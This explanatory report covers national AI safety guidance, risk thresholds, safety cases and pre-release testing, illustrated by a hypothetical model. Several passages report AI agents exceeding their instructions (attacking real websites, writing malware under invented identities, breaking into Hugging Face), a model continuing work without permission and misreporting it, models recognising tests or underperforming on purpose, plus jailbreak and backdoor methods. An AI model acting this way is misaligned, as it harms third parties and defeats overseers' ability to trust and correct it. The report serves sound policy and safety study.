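# Guidelines for AI safety research and secure deployment: what a national programme needs to cover

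## The terms, the risks and the public bodies involved

Guidelines on AI safety and secure deployment are advice for the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence and the organisations that use it. They cover how much risk is acceptable, what to test before release, who may have access to a system, what it may do without a person watching, and whom to tell when something goes wrong. Much of this advice comes from national AI safety or security institutes, which are public bodies. The oldest dates from November 2023. The institutes test AI systems and publish findings, but they normally cannot license or ban them.

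### One model from training to release

*Model weights* are the very large set of numbers that training a language model produces. Before training, these numbers are meaningless. A program has the model predict the next word of a passage, compares the prediction with the real text, adjusts the numbers slightly, and repeats this over an enormous body of writing. The weights are the asset to secure, because anyone with a copy can run the model and remove its safeguards.

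Larch is a *frontier model* if it is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The label is temporary, since a frontier model of 2024 is an ordinary one in 2026. A rule for frontier models therefore covers a different set of systems each year unless its drafters set a numerical threshold.

After its initial training, Larch will answer almost any request. The company therefore adds *safeguards*, measures that stop or limit harmful use or behaviour. It trains Larch to refuse certain requests, filters its inputs and outputs, and checks users' accounts when they sign up. Refusal training changes the model's weights, but the filter and account checks run on the company's servers, so neither applies if someone copies the weights and runs them elsewhere.

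Well before the public hears of Larch, the company's own engineers start using it to write code, run experiments or help build the next model. This is *internal deployment*. *External deployment* begins when the company gives people or organisations outside it access to Larch. The distinction is not always clear, since a government tester or a favoured customer may have Larch weeks before launch.

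External deployment can take two forms. The company can keep the weights on its servers and let customers send requests, so it can still change a filter, close an account or shut the model down. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes Larch an *open-weight model*, and nobody can undo the release.

How much that matters depends on how good the open models are. In a comparison limited to cyber tasks, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. If the estimate holds, a hacking skill that a company's filters block today could be free to download in about half a year.

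Finally, the company connects Larch to a browser, a terminal and an email account and gives it a task to pursue over many steps. Larch is now running as an *AI agent*. Agents can already work for hours on their own, write and debug code, manage calendars and shop, according to *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, a February 2026 notice from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement and standards agency. The same weights can answer a question in one window and run commands on a server in another. An error can do more direct harm when the model runs as an agent, because it may delete a folder or send a payment to the wrong account, whereas an error in a chat is a bad sentence that somebody may or may not act on.

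### Three sources of harm

The most familiar danger is misuse, in which a person gets Larch to help with something harmful. Kyle (2025), then Britain's technology secretary, gave the standard list in a letter to a parliamentary committee: chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Misuse requires access, so most of it comes after external deployment. Employees can also misuse Larch during internal deployment, but the company knows who they are. Once the weights are open, a determined user can remove its refusals and use it without any filter.

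Harm can also start with someone who steals Larch or tampers with it. Theft is possible as soon as Larch's weights are worth copying, which may be long before any announcement, and it gives the thief roughly what an open-weight release would have given everyone. Tampering can begin even earlier, because someone who slips doctored text into the training data may plant a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that makes the finished model misbehave. After an open release there is nothing left to steal, but anyone can alter a copy and pass it off as the original.

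In the remaining case, the system itself acts outside its instructions, without anyone intending harm or breaking into it. In February 2025 British ministers still spoke of this as something to keep in mind. Their statement to Parliament, which Parallel Parliament (2025) reproduces, cited that year's international AI safety report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for "the possibility" that risks would come "from the models themselves".

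In July 2026, UK AISI researchers set AI systems to attack simulated targets and gave them unrestricted internet access. Ten of the 122 systems targeted real websites instead, Eastern Eye reported. One wrote malicious software, contacted software owners under invented identities and tried to persuade them to install it. No real-world harm followed. The institute halted some of its testing, conceded that it should not have allowed open internet access without closer supervision, and reported the matter to Britain's cyber security and data protection authorities.

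The figure of ten in 122 is a poor guide to how a product on sale would behave, because researchers in such tests deliberately remove many of the restrictions that public versions carry, and these systems were instructed to hack something. The episode does show, however, that the outside world can be exposed to such systems during a test. Eastern Eye also described a case at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in which agents in a cyber security test passed messages to one another through an internal database and one of them later tried to hack another company.

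An agent can exceed its instructions whenever it is running with access to tools. This includes evaluation and internal deployment, as well as training if the company has it practise tasks on live software. Harm can therefore occur before release, and checks done only on launch day will miss it. American guidance has begun to reflect this. NIST's list of recent publications includes a set of key practices for incidents in "training and evaluation".

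The three sources overlap in practice. A thief usually steals a model to misuse it. An outsider can also plant instructions on a web page that make an agent reading it act against its user, which is both tampering and a departure from instructions. The distinction still matters when choosing a remedy, because a safeguard against one source may not work against another. Account checks will not prevent a break-in, for example, and locking the server room will not stop an agent that already has access to the systems.

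### Guidance, technical standard and law

A recommendation in any of these areas can take several legal forms, which people often confuse. One rule that can be written in each form is that staff and software should get only the access the job needs, which security engineers have long applied. If Larch is booking a business trip, it needs the traveller's calendar and a booking site, but not the payroll folder. The invented wordings below show this rule in each form.

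| Form | How the rule might read | Who writes it | What happens if a company ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | "Developers should give an agent access only to the tools and data that its task needs." | A government institute or agency | Nothing directly, though customers and journalists may ask why |
| Technical standard | "The agent shall run under its own account. The account shall start with no permissions. Each permission shall expire when the task ends. The operator shall log every permission it grants." | A standards body, usually with engineers from industry | The company cannot claim to meet the standard and may lose buyers who insist on it |
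| Law | "A provider must not give an agent more access than its task requires. The regulator may inspect a provider's records and fine a provider in breach." | A legislature, or a regulator that a legislature has empowered | An inspection, a fine or an order to stop |

The guidance leaves the reader to judge what a task "needs". An inspector could check each requirement in the standard, but a company might meet them all and still give the agent a permission it should never have had. The legal version is as vague as the guidance and carries a penalty, so legislators often set the duty and leave the detail to a standard. Guidance written as advice can also become binding, for example when a hospital copies the first row of the table into its contract with a supplier.

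Current American work on agents sits in the first two rows. NIST's initiative of February 2026 aims at "industry-led technical standards and protocols" for agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is guidance at an even earlier stage, a draft that the agency opened for public comment on 24 November 2026, with a deadline of 22 February. ("Uplift" is the extra help that a person gets from a model, compared with what they could do without it.)

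A government document can be officially signed without creating any duty for companies. For example, the executive order on AI and cybersecurity that President Trump signed in June 2026 does not compel AI companies to share information about their latest models (Axios, *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026). It helps to check whom such a document binds before reading what it asks for.

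### The national institutes and their names

A national AI safety or security institute is a public body that tests advanced models, researches their risks and advises governments and developers. UK AISI describes its work as testing leading systems before and after release, informing policymakers and studying possible remedies. It does not approve or ban models, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) stresses that it cannot force a company to hand one over. It relies on the companies' goodwill, and in the autumn of 2026 it lost its early access to models for 17 days after the White House intervened.

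Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the British institute, originally named the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023, around the time of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* calls it the first publicly backed body of its kind in the world, as does the institute itself. Critics at the time expected it to slow innovation or repeat work companies were already doing.

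The United States followed with a US AI Safety Institute inside NIST, part of the Department of Commerce. The institute grew out of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and its task was to develop "the testing, evaluations and guidelines" for safe innovation (NIST, 2024). Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organisations in ten other countries, including France and Japan.

On 14 February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference, Kyle announced that the British body would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later, he wrote to the committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". The UK government added a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, according to its *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, and said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

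After the change from "safety" to "security", the institute's research list still includes alignment (whether AI systems reliably behave as intended) and control (how to oversee a system that does not). Its remit therefore still covered harm from AI systems themselves, not only crime and terrorism.

Responsibility for the institute has also moved from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology to the Cabinet Office. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a fact sheet of 22 July, set out the move as part of a reorganisation of central government. Some of the institute's own web pages still list the old department.

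In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of "censorship and regulations" under "the guise of national security". The centre gained new duties, including representing American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. It now has a trade role as well as a measurement role, which foreign readers may want to remember when it assesses their countries' models.

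CAISI continued testing regardless. Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of unreleased models. It had also just signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

By October 2026 the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but this time little else changed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists six tasks that are almost word for word those the Commerce Department gave CAISI, with "SI" in place of "AI". They include voluntary agreements with developers, evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks, and checks for backdoors in adversaries' systems. Control of the centre may be shifting, though. On 12 October, CNA's *US AI testing agency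 officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials were to move to the White House.

### What "super intelligence" means in American documents

Researchers ordinarily use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical stage at which machines surpass people in every intellectual domain. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news': Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence'* gives both this meaning and the new official one, and the two have almost nothing in common.

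Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, sets the official meaning of "Super Intelligence". It requires federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The order's text, printed by the Hindustan Times in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives "SI" the same scope as the existing statutory term "artificial intelligence". That term covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people have set, so a simple program that forecasts electricity demand would seem to qualify. The change was largely about image. "We don't want to hear artificial because it's not artificial," Trump said, as quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*.

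Statutes keep the old wording, and agencies need not revise earlier regulations, contracts or grants, so both terms remain in use. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017) is the agency's long-standing topic page on AI under a new title, and it still lists the AI Risk Management Framework by its original name. Anyone searching for American guidance has to try both terms and all three names of the centre.

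The definition may change, because the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a statutory definition of "super intelligence" that reflects the capabilities of today's frontier systems. Unless Congress or the president adopts a different definition, "SI system" in an American guideline means any AI system, regardless of its capabilities.

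## How much risk is acceptable, and what evidence a release needs

Before releasing Larch, the hypothetical model from the previous section, the company has to decide how much harm it would accept and then show that the release stays within that limit.

A *risk threshold* limits how likely and how severe a harm may be, such as "no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance a year that Larch helps someone kill 100 people". A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which certain safeguards must be in place, such as "if Larch can write working attack software unaided, we restrict who may use it". In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, their comments on a draft NIST guideline, Schuett, Williams and colleagues make this distinction and advise against deciding a release by comparing a risk estimate with a risk threshold.

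*Marginal risk* is the harm that a release adds beyond what people could do with existing tools. If a poisoner can already find a recipe through a search engine, a chatbot that repeats it adds little risk, even if the transcript looks alarming.

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that the system poses no unacceptable risk. Someone must therefore decide which risks are unacceptable before a safety case can be finished.

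### How a threshold works

Suppose the company fears that criminals will use Larch to attack hospitals with ransomware, software that locks an organisation's files until it pays. The company first defines the harm precisely enough to recognise it, as a hospital losing access to its patient records for a week. Next it models the attack. The attacker has to get into the network, gain an administrator's rights, spread to other machines, destroy the backups and lock the files. Stolen passwords are cheap, so Larch may help most with the middle steps, where unskilled attackers now get stuck.

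The company therefore chooses a measurable sign there: Larch, working alone, takes over a replica hospital network in at least three of ten attempts. Finally, it writes down its response before anyone runs the test, because a company that sees the score first, with a launch date already booked, will find reasons to accept three in ten. If Larch reaches three, the company withholds public access until a filter has survived a month of attacks by hired testers.

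OpenAI sets two such thresholds in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). A model has High capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability if it could create unprecedented ones. The company applies these levels to biology and chemistry, cyber security and AI self-improvement. It tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (close to marginal risk), and either instantaneous or irremediable. A model with High capability needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one with Critical capability also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

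On 7 August 2026 OpenAI determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the threshold for critical cyber capabilities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for deployment. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and whatever earns a reward is strengthened. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. It was also responding to an incident in July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. OpenAI acted before it had proof that Astra had crossed the threshold. Waiting for proof would defeat the purpose of a threshold, which is to have safeguards ready before they are needed.

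### An estimate for Larch

Expected harm is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each succeeds and by the damage from each success. All the figures below are invented. They assume that 400 criminals a year try to attack a hospital and that a filter stops nine in ten of them from getting useful help.

| Situation | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Damage per success | Expected harm a year |
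|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing tools only | 400 | 1% | £20 million | £80 million |
| Larch, no filter | 400 | 3% | £20 million | £240 million |
| Larch with filter: attackers it blocks | 360 | 1% | £20 million | £72 million |
| Larch with filter: attackers who get through | 40 | 3% | £20 million | £24 million |

Without a filter, Larch's marginal risk is £160 million a year. The filter cuts that to £16 million and the total to £96 million. No filter on Larch could bring the total below £80 million, because blocked attackers go back to the tools they had before.

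If the company has set a risk threshold of £20 million a year in added harm, Larch passes on these numbers. Police records and insurance claims might allow estimates of the attempts and the damage to within a factor of two, and an error of that size in either one would put the marginal risk anywhere from £8 million to £32 million. The chance of success with Larch's help is much harder to estimate, because nobody has watched criminals use a model that is not yet out. Testers might defend any figure from 1.1%, which gives a marginal risk of £0.8 million, to 11%, which gives £80 million. This estimate largely determines the result, so whoever chooses it effectively decides whether Larch goes on sale.

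The filter's success rate could also change suddenly. If someone posts a trick that gets half the attackers past it, the marginal risk rises to £80 million even if every other figure stays the same.

Capability thresholds avoid some of this. Two testers can agree that Larch took over the replica network in three of ten runs, even if they disagree about what that means for real hospitals. Risk estimates are still useful for choosing safeguards, and Schuett and colleagues want developers to validate theirs. But averages can also mislead. Ten attacks a year costing £1 million each and a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a £100 billion disaster both average £10 million a year, but few governments would treat them alike.

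Counting only marginal risk is also flawed, because it can hide a large total risk. If a rival releases an equally capable model with no filter, "existing tools" now give every attacker a 3% chance. Larch's marginal risk falls to zero while hospitals still face £240 million of expected harm. Each developer can then truthfully say that its own release adds no risk. OpenAI could make a similar argument, since The Decoder reports that the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model.

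### A short safety case and how to defeat it

The company could use the following premises to argue that offering Larch to the public through its own servers creates no unacceptable risk of ransomware attacks on hospitals.

| Premise | Evidence for it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Larch cannot do it | Skilled testers, using a version without refusals, fail to take over the replica network | A team with better tools or more time succeeds, or Larch turns out to have underperformed on purpose |
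| Safeguards stop it | Hired attackers fail to get past the filter and the account checks | Someone finds a reliable way round the filter, or a thief copies the weights and runs Larch without it |
| Larch would not attempt it | Larch stays within its instructions over thousands of long tasks | Larch behaves differently when it recognises a test, or exceeds its permissions in real use |

If Larch cannot carry out the attack or usefully help with it, the company's safety argument needs no other premise. If Larch succeeds in the attack on the replica network, the argument has to rest on safeguards. Larch's good behaviour on its own tasks does little to protect against a criminal who disguises an attack as routine security work. Good behaviour matters most for preventing harm that a system starts by itself, as in the July 2026 tests in which agents targeted real websites.

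Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains a much longer argument of this type about misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its makers did not intend. One central claim is that severe, unnoticed misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with four lines of evidence. Experience with earlier models and the current alignment tests each support a judgement of "unlikely". Experiments with deliberately adversarial training and a review of how the company trained these models each support a judgement of "somewhat unlikely".

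No single line of evidence is enough to support "very unlikely", but the four together can be if they are largely independent, so that a mistake in one doesn't undermine the others. Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes. That would weaken the current tests, and also the record of earlier models to the extent that it rests on similar tests. In its September 2026 guidelines, OpenAI recommends tracking whether models notice they are being tested and setting a level of awareness that blocks further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

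### Two decisions in September 2026

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. The company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), distinguishes two levels of chemical and biological capability, CB-1, which relates to making known weapons, and CB-2, which relates to making novel ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2.

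For known weapons, Anthropic relies on the same expanded biological safeguards that it applied to two earlier models, while for novel weapons it argues that the model is not capable enough. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from the earlier Claude Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that led Anthropic to judge that model not capable enough. These weaknesses limit how far Opus 5.5 can replace scarce human experts. The comparison is reasonable, but any mistake in the judgement on Mythos 5.1 would carry over to Opus 5.5.

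For AI research, the card uses a clearer sign, a sustained doubling in the pace of development that Anthropic can attribute to AI. Anthropic reports that its internal measures do not show one. Writing about the preceding model in *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi complained that models had "saturated" the autonomy tests, scoring too high for the results to distinguish between them, and that Anthropic was going on "vibes". For Opus 5.5, the company could at least cite outside testing consistent with its conclusion. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design and METR among the external evaluators who tested the model before release.

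The card also shows how much the release depends on safeguards outside the model. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra protections used in production, the model refused a smaller share of malicious requests than any other model in the comparison. For cyber misuse, Anthropic chose a temporarily wider safety margin against *jailbreaks*, tricks that get a model past its safeguards, and accepted that its filters would block some harmless requests.

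OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but said on 28 September that it would not. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on how it reported its work to users. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes continued a project without asking permission and misreported what it had done. Jain also said that the model had improved on "laziness", the tendency to slacken when a task gets hard, but that a more persistent agent is more likely to push past a limit.

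The premise that failed here was "it would not attempt it". The published High and Critical levels do not cover that premise, because they measure what a model can do. OpenAI instead applied a standard of behaviour, and outsiders cannot tell how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short of it. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports Jain's statement that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but does not identify them. Reports in September said the launch had been scrapped or abandoned, but in November OpenAI still said it was holding the model back until it met the company's standards.

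### Evidence before training and at each stage

OpenAI now does some of its checks well before launch. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said in September 2026 that the industry's older frameworks focused on deploying finished models. According to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he said that OpenAI now writes explicit safety cases before any frontier reinforcement learning run that it expects to meaningfully raise a model's capabilities.

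OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, is more modest. The company wants to require structured safety documentation before such runs continue, but calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment.

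OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes those later stages. A model needs a safety review before it moves from a sealed research environment to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. During training, when the company is least sure how the model will behave, it relies more on isolation and monitoring. As the model gains wider access, the safety argument depends more on the model's alignment and on controls built into the surrounding system. Evidence that was sufficient for one stage may therefore be too weak for the next.

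All these reviews take place within OpenAI. An advisory group recommends safeguards, leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. In the November post, OpenAI says only that the advisory group "may" review a determination.

### Can a developer move its own threshold?

Companies can change the risk thresholds they set for themselves, as Anthropic did in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The new version centres on safety roadmaps and regular Risk Reports.

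The exception rests on the argument that if one developer stops while equally advanced rivals carry on, the dangerous capability arrives anyway, perhaps from a company that takes less care. For a related reason, OpenAI asks for shared standards so that cautious developers do not lose ground. The argument has force, but the exception removes much of what made the pledge useful. It is as if Larch had kept its test on the replica network but made its response depend on how a competitor was doing. The commitment is then weakest when competition is closest, which is also when a company is most tempted to cut corners.

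Anthropic's August Risk Report also records updated thresholds for automating AI research and for novel chemical and biological weapons. A month later, the company found that Opus 5.5 was below both. An updated threshold may be stricter or clearer, so the timing alone does not show that Anthropic loosened them. To judge the changes, a reader needs the old and new wording and the model's results against each.

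AI developers commonly revise their safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the policies it compared set conditions for halting development and also allowed for later changes. OpenAI was preparing a new version of its framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defends this practice by comparing early safety commitments to the first version of a product, which a company puts into use, finds faults in and improves. He wants critics to ask how often a company revises its framework and whether it resolves the questions it has left open. Those are fair tests, but a company could pass both while loosening its limits every year. Critics should also check whether each revision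 tightened or loosened the limits, and whether a model was about to exceed the old ones.

Companies did stop or slow training in 2026. OpenAI halted training of its most capable models for 11 days after a September incident, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. Anthropic had already given up the pledge that might have forced it to slow down, and it chose the length of the delay itself.

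### Should governments set the limit?

The developer earns the revenue from Larch, while hospitals and their patients bear much of the harm if the estimate is wrong. This is the main reason to let elected governments decide how much risk is acceptable, and OpenAI accepts part of this argument. In *People must remain in control of the future*, from the end of November 2026, the company writes that society must decide how far machine intelligence should exceed human intelligence. In another post, quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, it says any move to AI that improves itself without human involvement should depend on "informed democratic choices". But as InfoCom points out, the November proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.

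Under existing rules, developers still decide how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI (2026) explained in May how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but said its own Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for defining and managing the most serious risks.

The usual objection to setting numerical limits in law is that the science is too weak. Karnofsky warns that the main risks are poorly understood, that premature rules could be badly designed, and that research alone might take decades to mature. OpenAI's November proposal illustrates the problem, because it would base shared capability thresholds largely on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that gives every correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and better models have lower scores. OpenAI's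 chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code. A law that used perplexity to limit capability could therefore miss a model that became dangerous by reasoning for longer.

That is a good argument against writing a test score into a statute, but a much weaker one against governments deciding what harm is tolerable. A parliament can judge a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of mass casualties too high without knowing how to test Larch. The parliament could also require developers to publish their thresholds before testing and to justify each revision to a body outside the company. An official reading Larch's file would then see that the release depended on a success rate between 1.1% and 11%,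 and could ask why the company chose 3%.

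## Testing before release: what is measured and what the results show

Larch's safety case had three premises, and each needs its own kind of test. The company runs a *capability evaluation* to learn whether Larch can take over a hospital network. This measures what a model can do when testers try to get its best performance. The company also runs a *safeguard evaluation*, in which someone tries to defeat the protections, to learn whether the filter would stop a criminal. A *propensity evaluation* checks for harmful things that a model does without anyone asking. In a *human uplift trial*, testers give the model to some people and not to others, and compare how the two groups do. This could help estimate the criminals' chance of success with the model's help, which was the hardest figure to estimate for Larch.

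For ransomware attacks on hospitals, the company might design the tests like this.

| Test | Task | Set-up | Score | What the company could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | Take over a replica hospital network | Larch without refusals, with good tools and a large budget | Takeovers in ten runs | Whether Larch can carry out the attack alone |
| Safeguard evaluation | Get useful help with the attack from the product on sale | Hired attackers face the refusals, the filter and the account checks | Hours of work before they find a reliable way through | How long the safeguards would delay a skilled criminal |
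| Propensity evaluation | Repair a faulty server where a forbidden shortcut would help | Larch works alone, and nobody mentions attacks | Share of runs in which it takes the shortcut | How often Larch oversteps in settings like this one |
| Human uplift trial | Attack the replica network | Chance decides which novices get Larch and which get only a search engine | Difference in completion rates | How much Larch would help criminals of similar skill |

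Testers switch safeguards off to measure capability and leave them on to measure protection.

### Capability: attacking a simulated company

UK AISI's simpler hacking tests are *capture-the-flag* challenges, in which a model finds a weakness in one system and retrieves a hidden piece of text. A real intrusion links dozens of such steps across many machines, and a model that solves individual challenges may still fail to complete the full sequence. The institute therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated company network in which a full takeover requires 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance. It estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them.

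In UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, testers gave Anthropic's model access to the network, told it to attack and let it use up to 100 million *tokens* (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per run. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 runs and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. UK AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it a way in. Nobody was defending the test network, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms.

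The institute then received a later *checkpoint*, or saved version, of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. No model had finished Cooling Tower before.

On 1 December 2026 UK AISI published results from a much harder range, Zero Energy. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The models started without login credentials and had to gain administrative control of the research department's Windows systems. The builders had planted no route to that goal. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra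 succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A typical successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

These results have large caveats, many of them listed in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The testers had disabled the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection but no security team, and one of the stronger Windows defences was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A router error also let the models reach internal services that they should have had to hack their way into. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive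 Capabilities*, he also noted that many live networks may be less secure than this one.

Models still fail most of the harder tests on real products. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from the private testing firm Irregular, describes challenges on real software and hardware, again with no planted weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at the easy, medium and hard levels, but most medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any at the top level.

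UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 is the main public source on the longer trend and draws on two years of testing. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology summarises it in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. Models could complete hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, up from below 5% two years earlier. The length of some cyber tasks they could do unaided was doubling roughly every eight months.

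UK AISI calculates that length, or *time horizon*, by estimating how long each task would take a human expert and finding the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes. By February 2026 the institute had cut its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, and the next two leading models exceeded that trend. An official using the earlier published figure to plan for 2026 would have expected horizons to grow about threefold in a year, whereas the February estimate implies nearly sixfold growth. Both estimates are uncertain for long tasks, because the institute has only six tasks of eight hours or more.

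### What ten runs can establish

Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 runs, but its success rate over thousands of runs might be far from 30%. A true rate of about 7% would produce three or more successes in ten only 2.5% of the time, and a true rate of about 65% would produce three or fewer just as rarely. The 95% interval is therefore about 7% to 65%. The same calculation for 6 of 10 gives about 26% to 88%.

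The two intervals overlap widely, though overlap alone does not show that the two rates are equal. If the checkpoints were equally able and chance alone distributed the nine successes among the twenty runs, a split at least as uneven as six and three would occur about 37% of the time. The apparent doubling on The Last Ones could therefore easily be luck. The later checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower is better evidence that the model had improved.

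Small samples also make thresholds less reliable. The company behind Larch will add extra safeguards if the model attempts three or more takeovers in ten runs. If Larch's true rate is exactly 30%, it will still score two or fewer about 38% of the time, and the company will release it without those safeguards. With 30 takeovers in 100 runs, the interval would narrow to roughly 21% to 40%. At the newer Astra's typical cost on Zero Energy, 100 runs would cost about $17,000, so computing costs are hardly the obstacle to larger samples.

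A model that passes every test run may still fail in use. If it misbehaves with probability *p* on each run, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so the failure rate could still be 1% after 300 clean runs, or 0.1% after 3,000. For a product that handles a million tasks a day, a rate of 0.1% means a thousand failures daily. The estimate also depends on the test runs resembling the tasks the model will meet in use, which testers can rarely guarantee.

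### Safeguards: how long until someone gets through

Safeguard evaluation relies on *red-teaming*, in which people or systems act as an adversary would. The *Trends Report* measured one kind of protection by how long UK AISI's experts took to find a *universal jailbreak*, a general method for getting around a model's safety rules. That time rose roughly 40-fold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours, but the testers still got past the safeguards of every system they tried.

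If a jailbreak takes several hours of expert work, that is a real obstacle for a casual attacker but a minor expense for a ransomware gang. This measure can also become outdated quickly. In February 2026, AISI published an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so attackers may no longer need experts.

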